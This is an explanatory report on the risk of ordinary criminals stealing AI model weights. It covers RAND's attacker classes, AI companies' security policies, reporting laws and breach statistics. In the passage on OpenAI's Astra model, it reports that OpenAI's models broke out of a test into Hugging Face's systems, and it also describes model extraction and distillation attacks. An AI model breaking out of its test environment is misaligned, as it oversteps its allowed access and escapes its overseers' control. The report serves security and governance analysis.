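# Theft of AI model weights by ordinary criminals

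## What are model weights, and who might steal them?

An AI model's weights are the numbers that its training produces. A developer starts with a large network of more or less random numbers, feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data, and adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the network gives useful answers. The adjusted numbers are, for practical purposes, the model. They are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without its developer. Discussion of such theft centres on foreign intelligence services, which have the most resources. Ordinary criminals, who break into companies for money with a stolen login or a purchased tool, come up much less often, and it is unclear how much of what people say about spies applies to them.

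The files are big but manageable. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 for anyone to download. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters (learned numbers). The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which is a little over half a byte per parameter and fits on a single consumer hard drive.

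Making such a file costs far more than using it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors for RAND, an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost but still needs knowledge of the model's architecture, the pattern in which the numbers connect, and computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Many employees know the architecture, and an outsider might work it out from the weights. The price per token is low, but the thief must first pay for access to suitable hardware. Kimi K3's page lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips as a compatible machine, so a thief with a model of that size would have to rent or buy comparable hardware.

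There is usually more than one copy to steal. Developers save the weights at intervals during training. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as good as the finished model. RAND listed five settings in which a company has to protect its models: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations run by a separate organisation. It also warned about copies that the security team has forgotten or never knew about, such as checkpoints left over from training or a duplicate that a researcher made for temporary use and never deleted. As a precedent, it cited Uber, which kept backups of databases holding user data away from its live systems, in a less secure environment where attackers found them.

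Some developers give the weights away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a range of access, starting with models that nobody outside the company can use. Other models are available through an app, as with the image generator Midjourney. Outside programmers can call some models from their own software or adapt them to their needs, as with Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. These models are all called closed because the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone may download the weights, so there is no reason to steal them. RAND left open-weight models out because guarding a copy achieves nothing once the weights are public.

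Once a model's weights have been published or stolen, nobody can take the copies back. Hosting sites can delete a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this deters many casual users, but anyone who has already saved the files can keep them or post them elsewhere. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points out that the developer of a closed model can tighten its safety filters, watch for suspicious use, cut off a customer or switch the model off, but has none of these powers over weights that other people hold. Whoever has the files can also retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Theft is worse than publication in one respect, because a company that plans to publish can remove dangerous material from the training data beforehand or release the model in stages, and a company whose closed model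 is stolen may have done neither.

### Stolen accounts and imitation models

News reports and official statements also use "theft" for at least two other things that happen to AI models, both far more common than copying weights.

Weight theft can be confused with the use of a model through somebody else's account. A criminal who obtains a customer's password or access key can use a closed model at the customer's expense or resell the access, a practice known as LLMjacking. This does not give the criminal a copy of the weights. The provider still filters and logs every request, and can end the access by cancelling the key. Part of the confusion arises because a stolen login may also be the first step towards the weights, if it belongs to an employee and gives access to the company's internal systems.

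The other is distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies commonly use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but rivals can use it too. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and said distillation was a common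 and neutral practice, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper.

No weights left Anthropic's servers in the distillation campaigns it described. The distiller has to train a different model, which has its own weights. Anthropic adds that distillation on this scale takes advanced chips, so it suits rival AI developers better than ordinary criminals.

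RAND used a broader definition. It studied the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights and included distillation among its 38 methods of attack, so its totals cover more than break-ins. It also listed an intermediate case, model extraction, in which an attacker asks a model enough questions to calculate its actual weights from the answers. Researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models (the embedding matrices, which turn tokens into numbers and back) through ordinary paid access. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether anyone could recover a whole model this way, with assessments ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". From here on, weight theft means obtaining the developer's own numbers, which would include extracting a whole model without any intrusion.

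### RAND's five classes of attacker

How well a company should guard its weights depends on who might try to steal them. Nevo and his co-authors interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on the theft of research know-how, reprints both sets of definitions unchanged.

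| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the victim | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2: likely stops most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks |
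| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals; or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders have significant access | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
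| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation, and each class includes the abilities of those below it. RAND described the classes as thresholds along a continuum. It told readers to treat the titles as examples and to follow the definition where a title and its definition disagree.

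The classes sort operations as well as people, although their titles mostly name kinds of people. A capable hacking group that sends the same bait to thousands of companies is running an OC1 or OC2 operation. If the group spends months targeting one AI developer, that operation belongs in OC3.

A security level means that a system can probably withstand attackers in the class with the same number. RAND gave each level a benchmark list of protections, each building on the level below, but deliberately did not say which level any company should reach. The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, but they differed over details at SL3 and over fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The scale is therefore most reliable at the lowest levels, which match the abilities of most criminals.

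### Where ordinary criminals fall on the scale

Here, "commodity criminal" means an attacker who wants money, relies on bought or widely known tools and access, and lacks a state's resources. RAND's scale of attackers has no such class, but Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, describes the scale as running upwards from "opportunistic, financially driven criminals", which puts them near the bottom. Most commodity criminals belong in OC2, the class for a lone professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000. The better organised reach into OC3, where the budget ceiling is a hundred times as high and the staff grows from one to ten.

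Criminals who buy access are harder to place in RAND's scheme, which assumes that outside attackers in OC2 and OC3 begin with no access to the victim. They can buy it from an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into organisations and sells the way in. The scheme can count the purchase as part of the operation's budget, but the buyer then has access that one would not expect from the description of a lone opportunist. A criminal who signs in with an employee's credentials looks like the employee to the company's systems.

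The distinction between OC2 and OC3 is less clear for attackers with insider access. RAND excluded insiders from the threats that SL2 is meant to stop, but called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Protection against insiders starts at SL3, and RAND noted that it also helps against outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices. Stopping a criminal with an OC2 budget and a valid stolen login may therefore require some of the defences that RAND reserved for OC3. How often that happens is an empirical question.

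OC3 includes world-renowned criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. A ransomware gang with ten specialists and a million dollars has little in common with a senior researcher who has no hacking skill but has authorised access to the files. RAND acknowledged these differences but grouped the attackers together because defending well against each of them costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark combines the measures for all of them.

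That is sensible for someone drawing up a security budget, but it makes the danger from criminals harder to judge. When RAND estimated how feasible each method of attack was for a class, it scored the member of the class best placed to carry it out, so a high score for OC3 may reflect what the researcher can do and be almost no guide to what the gang can do. Company promises are ambiguous in the same way. A developer that has closed off every route from outside but still lets hundreds of staff copy the weights falls short of SL3, yet it may be well protected against the criminals considered here. The reverse can also happen, when a developer has strict controls on staff but neglects a server facing the internet.

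Any single scale would have this problem, and RAND acknowledged that it had combined funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and prior access into one number. Zhang's alternative, designed for judging who might misuse a published model, rates an adversary separately on technical sophistication, domain knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Those separate ratings would distinguish the gang from the researcher. However, they don't include access to the victim, which may be the most important factor in weight theft.

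The upper boundary, between criminals and states, is also unclear. A thief who can't use what he has stolen can sell it to someone who can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues raise this possibility for stolen research techniques, which are worthless to anyone without the computers and engineers to apply them, and the same logic would apply to weights too large for the thief to run. North Korea's state hackers steal cryptocurrency to raise money for their government, so a profit motive does not prove that an attacker is an ordinary criminal. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, states are also seeking American AI technology by recruiting insiders and by getting their own people hired for remote jobs under false pretences. An operative hired that way is hard to classify, because insider access suggests OC3 but government backing suggests OC4.

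The workable rule is to classify thieves by the means behind the theft. A criminal who breaks in with purchased tools and later sells the weights to an intelligence service is still a commodity criminal, and the same defences would have stopped him whoever the buyer was. A state unit that steals for cash is not a commodity criminal, because it can call on people, time and infrastructure that no ordinary criminal has. The buyer's identity matters a great deal for what happens after the theft. It also affects motive, since a state willing to pay would give criminals a reason to steal weights they could not use themselves.

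## Do AI companies' security plans cover ordinary criminals?

AI companies' published plans for securing model weights mostly do consider ordinary criminals, contrary to the common view that they focus on foreign governments. Anthropic and Google both say their protections should stop attackers without state backing, and for most of the dangerous capabilities they cover, neither aims for the security needed to stop a determined government. OpenAI promises protection without naming any type of outside attacker. The plans are weaker in other respects, because the promises depend on how dangerous a model is, the companies have left themselves room to decide that less protection is enough, and outsiders can check very little.

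AI companies' security plans are often called frontier safety policies. The American nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. Each policy identifies capabilities that could lead to mass harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets out what the company will do once a model has them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) notes that other safeguards may stop working if the weights are lost, which is why weight security belongs in these policies. Because the policies are meant to prevent catastrophes, they might not cover a model that lacks such capabilities, even if it would be worth a great deal to a thief.

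### Which attackers the plans name

Anthropic's policy groups protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under an earlier version, a model met the ASL-3 Security Standard if it was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal its weights. The October 2024 version listed the attackers covered: hacktivists, criminal hacking groups, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded a handful of private groups with state-like resources and state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. The list includes commodity criminals and most of the attackers in RAND's class OC3.

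On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude more insiders from the standard, according to its list of updates (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic put the standard into effect that month with the release of Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

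A criminal with an employee's stolen login is an outsider, so the exclusion of sophisticated insiders does not apply to him. But he can use whatever access the employee has, and a company that has decided not to defend against sophisticated insiders has less reason to restrict that access. Anthropic's earlier plans suggest that it meant to restrict it anyway. In October 2024 it published a non-binding description of future controls that would end permanent high-privilege access to the weights. Staff would get only temporary access, after using a hardware security device, giving a reason and getting another employee's approval. Most researchers would work through tools that never touch the weights directly, and decoy files of fake weights would expose intruders.

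Google's framework for models from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, borrows RAND's security levels. For models that reach a dangerous threshold in weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". Google's examples include dedicated insider-risk teams, identity checks for staff with sensitive access, and test attacks that imitate well-funded hacking groups. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as a higher bar for misuse risks than the previous version set.

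Google justifies stopping at 2+ for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by arguing that the people who would gain most from a model's help have low to medium resources, and so are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at the OC3 level. That is reasonable if the thief and the user are the same person. But a better-equipped gang could steal the model and sell or publish it, and those people would then only have to buy or download it.

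Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that can help with cyberattacks. It still thinks stronger security for such a model is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because society can adapt and defenders can automate their work too. Google recommends stronger security, including protection against leading state operations, only for models that speed up AI research itself. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and level 4 for one that can replace any of Google's own teams working on AI capabilities.

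OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers only to "external and internal adversaries". Its required practices would make a criminal's work harder. Staff must use multi-factor authentication on company-managed devices, they can access only what their jobs require, and a team on call around the clock monitors the logs. But the framework does not specify whether these measures should withstand a ransomware gang, an intelligence agency or some other level of attacker. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, is more specific about the weights, listing encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logging. It has a separate entry for insiders but does not describe outside attackers either.

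Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, promised to protect models it rated high or critical risk against hacking and exfiltration, but did not name an attacker. For critical-risk models, it limited the promise to what was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI's Risk Management Framework, published that August, said the company's security was sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. That commitment covers criminals, but the framework made no similar commitment about states.

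| Plan | Attackers named | Attackers left out | Protection promised | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 Security Standard (as of May 2025) | Criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, hacktivists, ordinary insiders, untargeted state campaigns | States that target the company; sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | "Highly protected" against theft | Model reaches a set capability threshold |
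| Google (April 2026) | Insiders and well-resourced non-state outsiders | Leading state operations, except where a model could automate AI research | Level 2+ for misuse risks; level 3 or 4 for models that speed up AI research | Model reaches a "critical capability level" |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | "External and internal adversaries" | None stated | A list of security practices; at the top threshold, a halt until stronger standards exist | Model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability |
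| Meta (February 2025) | None | None stated | Protection against hacking and exfiltration | Model rated high or critical risk |
| xAI (August 2025) | A motivated non-state actor | States, by implication | Security sufficient to prevent theft | None stated |

### When the protections apply

Most of these promises take effect when testing shows that a model has a dangerous capability. This now leaves little gap for the leading models. Anthropic has applied its standard since May 2025, and OpenAI had released a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Protection is less certain for checkpoints. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, but a late checkpoint can exist for some time before that. Google does examine checkpoints during development and can apply protections early,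 and its general security covers all its models. But the recommended security level for a capability applies only after someone has found that the model has it.

Google's plan also has wide exceptions. Google can accept a lower level of security if that level matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It argues that protecting one model well does little for society when a rival leaves an equally capable one poorly guarded. This is a fair point about public danger, but it also means that a careless rival can lower the standard Google holds itself to.

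Google says it has aligned itself with the goals of RAND's levels but not with the concrete measures RAND listed for them, which also leaves it room to choose its own measures. In Google's examples, the additions for level 3 include measures to prevent "unilateral access", so that no single person can reach the weights alone. These would be among the most useful measures against a stolen login, yet Google recommends only level 2+ for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Google may already have such controls, since its lists are illustrative and it says its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended levels.

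OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a halt to further development at the Critical threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes stricter controls, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and a pause on internal Astra work that did not yet meet them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reported a two-week pause in one kind of training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

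The policy therefore cost OpenAI time and money, which suggests that such documents are not only for show. It is much less clear how much the episode improved protection against theft. OpenAI said its safeguards had to cover two routes to severe harm: malicious use of the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself. The safeguards it described against malicious users were refusals, filters and closer monitoring of risky accounts, none of which would restrain a thief running a stolen copy. The new controls on research systems, such as stronger isolation from the internet and fewer standing privileges, would also hinder a human intruder, but OpenAI introduced them after its own models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework to bring these safeguards together.

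GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from a research organisation that studies AI governance, explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy tied each capability level to required protections, and that the company committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which are meant to quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, covers the ASLs in an appendix. The attacker list in the table comes from the older policy, where a reader could look up the standard for each threshold. Readers now have to rely more on the Risk Reports to learn which protections apply.

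### What the law requires

GovAI describes company policies as a foundation for legislation in the European Union, California and New York. Those rules do not single out nation-states as the main threat either.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure, but it does not specify which attackers the protection must withstand. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance published in July 2025, requires signatories to set a security goal that specifies the attackers they intend to stop, including "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". Ordinary criminals count as non-state external threats, while states are included only if a company expects them to attack.

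The Code does not guarantee that the public will see a company's security goal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the Code's headings on unreleased weights, access to them, insiders and security checks, but it does not say which outsiders OpenAI means to stop. OpenAI calls the document a public summary of its European framework, so the full version may well name them. The Code also does not cover every company and model. Meta declined to sign it, although Article 55 still binds Meta, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Code's security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, so each strong open-weight release, such as Kimi K3, shrinks the set of models the commitment covers.

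California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power must publish a framework. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". That wording covers both criminals and spies, but the law sets no minimum standard of security, so a company could comply by publishing a modest plan and following it.

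The duty to report a theft varies more. Under the European Code, a company must send the EU's AI Office a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning of it. California allows 15 days for a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company would therefore probably not have to report to California that a gang had copied its model and quietly sold it.

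New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 treated theft of a frontier model's weights as a reportable incident if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that replaced much of its text with language from California's law. The amended act keeps a 72-hour reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's, and takes effect in January 2027.

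Other laws cover some of the remaining cases. Companies listed on American stock exchanges, including Google's parent company and Meta, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Reports under the AI laws go to officials, who do not routinely publish them. A company could therefore lose model weights to criminals and meet every legal duty without the public hearing of it, so the absence of a public report is only weak evidence that no theft has taken place.

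### What outsiders can check

AI companies publish their security policies but keep most details of the security itself private, partly because a detailed account would help an attacker. Google has specialists try to break into its infrastructure, a practice called penetration testing, and uses the results to improve it. It also aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. These arrangements may work well, but readers can't verify that from what Google publishes.

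OpenAI relies more on outside auditors. Its *Preparedness Framework* calls for regular third-party audits and public summaries of their results, and its newer framework cites two common forms of assurance. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company has an organised system for managing security risks. A SOC 2 Type II report gives an auditor's opinion on whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months. Both are useful, particularly against the routine failures that let criminals in, but neither shows whether a capable gang could reach the weights. Criminals do break into companies that hold both.

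Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its Risk Reports and sets rules for choosing reviewers, giving them access and redacting what the public sees. According to Anthropic's list of updates, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to help oversee the company, has been able to request such a review since April 2026 and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers with inside access can examine more than the policy shows. Anthropic's own disclosures have been less useful on security. When it reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it admitted four shortfalls, all in how it tested its models' capabilities. That did not show whether its security had met every requirement or had received less scrutiny.

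Other assessments are based on the companies' written plans. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. Those scores are low, but they are for plans covering all kinds of risk, not just theft of weights. A company may also guard its weights well despite a vague framework, or fail to follow a precise one.

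### Companies with no published plan

METR's list of twelve companies leaves out most of the organisations that hold valuable weights. Few inference providers, cloud hosts or start-ups have published anything comparable. This matters less for many inference providers, because much of what they run is open-weight. But some also hold private weights that could be stolen, such as a model that a customer has adapted with its own data or a closed model that a developer has licensed them to host. Developers can set security terms for their hosts by contract, but outsiders rarely see the contracts.

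The AI laws do little to fill this gap, because their duties fall on developers, mostly large ones. A start-up with a valuable specialised model may fall below both California's revenue threshold and the training computation at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Cloud hosts do have obligations under general cybersecurity law, but these treat a model's weights like any other file. The EU's NIS2 directive, for example, requires cloud providers to manage security risks and to give authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

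OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require inference providers, and businesses that build products on AI models, to secure the systems they control, as developers would also have to. Until such rules exist, the best public security commitments will come from a few very large companies with big security teams. Criminals who look for the easiest target are more likely to break into one of the other companies.

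## How do criminals usually break into companies?

Most criminals get into a company by exploiting a flaw in its software, signing in with a stolen password or tricking an employee. In the largest public collection of cases, software flaws recently overtook stolen logins as the most common starting point, although stolen logins still play a part in more attacks overall. These statistics cover organisations of every kind, few of which resemble an AI developer, so they are a better guide to how criminals work than to the risk any one company faces.

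### How Verizon counts breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, with victims in 145 countries. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, investigates some cases itself and gets the rest from public disclosures and almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and the specialist firms that companies call in after an attack. An event counts as a breach only if somebody unauthorised definitely obtained data. If an intruder got into an AI company but nobody could establish whether he had copied anything, Verizon would count the case as an incident, not a breach.

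Verizon describes every case in a common vocabulary that covers who attacked, what they did, which systems they reached and what harm followed. Most attacks have several steps. An intruder might trick an employee into revealing a password, sign in with it and then install ransomware, which locks the victim's files until the victim pays. To work out how a breach began, Verizon looks for the earliest action it can establish, which it calls the initial access vector. In this example, the vector would be the trick. If investigators had found only the login, the vector would be credential abuse, so the recorded vector depends partly on how far back the evidence goes.

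The vector figures leave out breaches that employees caused by mistake or by misusing their access. That leaves about 20,000 cases.

### Software flaws and stolen logins

Exploited software flaws began 31% of these breaches, up from 20% in the previous edition. Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, below phishing at 16%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) says this is the first time in the report's 19-year history that credential theft was not the most common starting point. The comparison probably covers fewer than 19 years, since Verizon says it has tracked initial access vectors for "a few years".

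Part of the fall in credential abuse comes from Verizon now counting pretexting separately. A phisher sends a message and waits for somebody to click, whereas in pretexting the attacker keeps up a conversation under a false identity, for example by phoning the IT help desk as an employee who has lost his password. Pretexting often leads to the use of a credential, so some of the 6% of cases in the new category would otherwise have counted as credential abuse. Without the new category, credential abuse would have stood at 16%, so the change explains three of the nine percentage points lost. Software flaws would have been the most common way in by a wide margin either way.

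The new ranking covers only the first step of an attack, so it is a poor reason to worry less about stolen logins. Credential abuse appeared at some point in 39% of breaches, three times the share that began with it. Exploited software flaws appeared in 32%, barely more than the share that began with one. Attackers seem to use flaws mostly to get in, and credentials both to get in and to move around afterwards. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from CIS, a nonprofit that contributes data to Verizon, highlights that intruders who gained more powerful access than they started with did so without exploiting a software flaw in 83% of cases.

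Whether criminals appear to attack mostly machines or people also depends on which categories are added together. About 35% of breaches began with phishing, pretexting or credential abuse, slightly more than began with software flaws. Not all of that 35% involved a login, because some phishing messages deliver malicious software instead of collecting passwords.

Slow patching probably explains much of the rise in exploited flaws. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. Verizon found that the more than 13,000 organisations in its data had fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws in their systems, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation also had more of these flaws to fix, 16 instead of 11. AI is a less likely explanation, as Help Net Security points out, because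 the cases predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

Changes in Verizon's methods may also explain part of the jump from 20% to 31%. For this edition, Verizon recruited more contributors and collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. These often exploit a single flaw in a widely used product. In 2025, a gang using the name Cl0p compromised more than 100 organisations through a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a business software package. Each victim can count as a separate breach with the same cause. Exploited flaws have probably become more common, but the figures may exaggerate the increase.

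### Break-ins through suppliers

Third parties played a part in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. Verizon's definition covers much more than break-ins through a supplier's network. It includes any breach in which the attacker exploited a flaw in a vendor's product, even if the vendor itself was never attacked. Most of the exploited flaws in the previous section's 31% therefore count as third-party breaches too, so the two increases partly overlap.

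The definition also covers more direct failures by suppliers. If a supplier holds the customer's data, the attacker can break into the supplier or steal the customer's account there. Other suppliers have a connection into the customer's systems, which is how thieves reached the American retailer Target more than a decade ago. In a 2025 campaign that combined both, attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft Drift, an add-on to the customer-records service Salesforce, and used them to copy the records that Drift's customers kept on Salesforce. One victim was the security company Zscaler, so in-house expertise gives little protection when the tokens are stolen from a supplier.

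Suppliers are often slow to fix basic weaknesses in how people sign in. Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code or a hardware key. In data from inside suppliers' cloud accounts, Verizon found that only 23% of the suppliers had fully fixed missing or badly configured MFA. Suppliers closed half of the individual MFA gaps within about a month but left roughly a third open. They took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions.

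The 77% figure counts any supplier with at least one account lacking MFA, even if it protected hundreds of others. But an attacker may need only one account, particularly if it belongs to an administrator. In a separate set of cloud data, 37% of organisations had an administrator account with MFA switched off on a service that rents out computing infrastructure. The figure was 14% on Snowflake, a data-storage service whose customers had suffered a widely reported wave of thefts. Verizon guesses that most Snowflake customers had learned from those thefts. This weakness matters for model weights whenever a developer licenses a model to an outside host, because the developer then depends on the security of the host's logins as well as its own.

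### Why Mandiant's figures differ

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates intrusions for clients. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of this work in 2025. Here too, exploited flaws were the most common way in, at 32%, for the sixth year running. In a separate breakdown of Mandiant's cloud cases, reported by SecurityWeek, they ranked near the bottom.

| How the attack began | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
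|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Phishing message | 16% | 6% (email) | 15% (email) |
| Live deception | 6% (pretexting) | 11% (voice phishing) | 23% (voice phishing) |
| Compromise of a third party | Counted separately | 5% | 17% |
| Insider | Misuse and mistakes excluded | 6% | 14% |

The near-identical figures for exploited flaws are partly a coincidence, because the two companies study different victims and sort them by different rules. Verizon combines many sources, including bulk data on ransomware, and its cases include thousands of small businesses. Mandiant's cases come from organisations that hire a specialist firm. High-tech companies were its most common clients in 2025, at 17% of investigations.

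Some of Mandiant's categories have no equivalent among Verizon's main vectors. Mandiant labelled 10% of cases "prior compromise", meaning that one group of attackers used a foothold that another had established. Verizon would presumably look for the flaw or password that let the first group in. Mandiant's figure for third parties is 5%, compared with Verizon's 48%, but it covers only attackers who broke into one organisation and used that access to reach another. Mandiant counts attacks through a flaw in a vendor's product as exploits.

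Mandiant's "stolen credentials" category also leaves out some break-ins that use an employee's login. Mandiant typically uses the label when the first sign of trouble is an attacker logging in with valid details. If a criminal persuades a help desk to reset an employee's password and then logs in as that employee, Mandiant counts the case as voice phishing. Stolen credentials fell from 16% of Mandiant's cases in 2024 to 9% in 2025, but voice phishing rose noticeably over the same period, so some criminals may just have changed how they get logins.

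The cloud cases probably differ because the service's operator maintains much of the underlying software, which leaves customers less to patch, and because anyone who signs in as an authorised user can often reach the data directly. SecurityWeek attributes the high share of voice phishing largely to two criminal groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, so one or two active groups can evidently change these percentages a lot. Even so, AI developers do much of their work on cloud systems, so the cloud figures may be a better guide to their exposure than the overall figures.

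Missing evidence affects all three columns. Mandiant calculates its overall shares only from cases where it could identify the vector. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a Mandiant vice president's summary of the findings, warns that many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, while some intruders stay hidden for nearly 400. When both happen, the record of how the intruder got in is gone before anyone investigates. The shares therefore probably leave out long, quiet intrusions more often than quick, noisy ones.

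### Criminals and states in the data

Most attackers in these cases want money. Verizon found that organised criminal groups made up most of the outside attackers, while state-affiliated attackers were involved in 14% of breaches. Espionage was a motive in 13%.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that 41% of the groups it observed in 2025 were financially motivated, down from 55% the year before, and 16% were espionage groups, up from 8%. The other 43% had some other motive or none that Mandiant could establish. These figures can't be compared directly with Verizon's, because Mandiant counted groups and Verizon counted breaches. One gang that robs a hundred companies could account for a hundred of Verizon's breaches.

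Published figures on how breaches begin combine attacks by criminals and spies. The regional figures in Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) help to separate the two, but only partly. In Northern America, 98% of breaches had a financial motive and only 3% involved espionage (a breach can have more than one motive). There, 30% of breaches began with exploited flaws, 20% with credential abuse and 12% with phishing. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where 27% of breaches involved espionage, 47% began with exploited flaws and only 6% with credential abuse.

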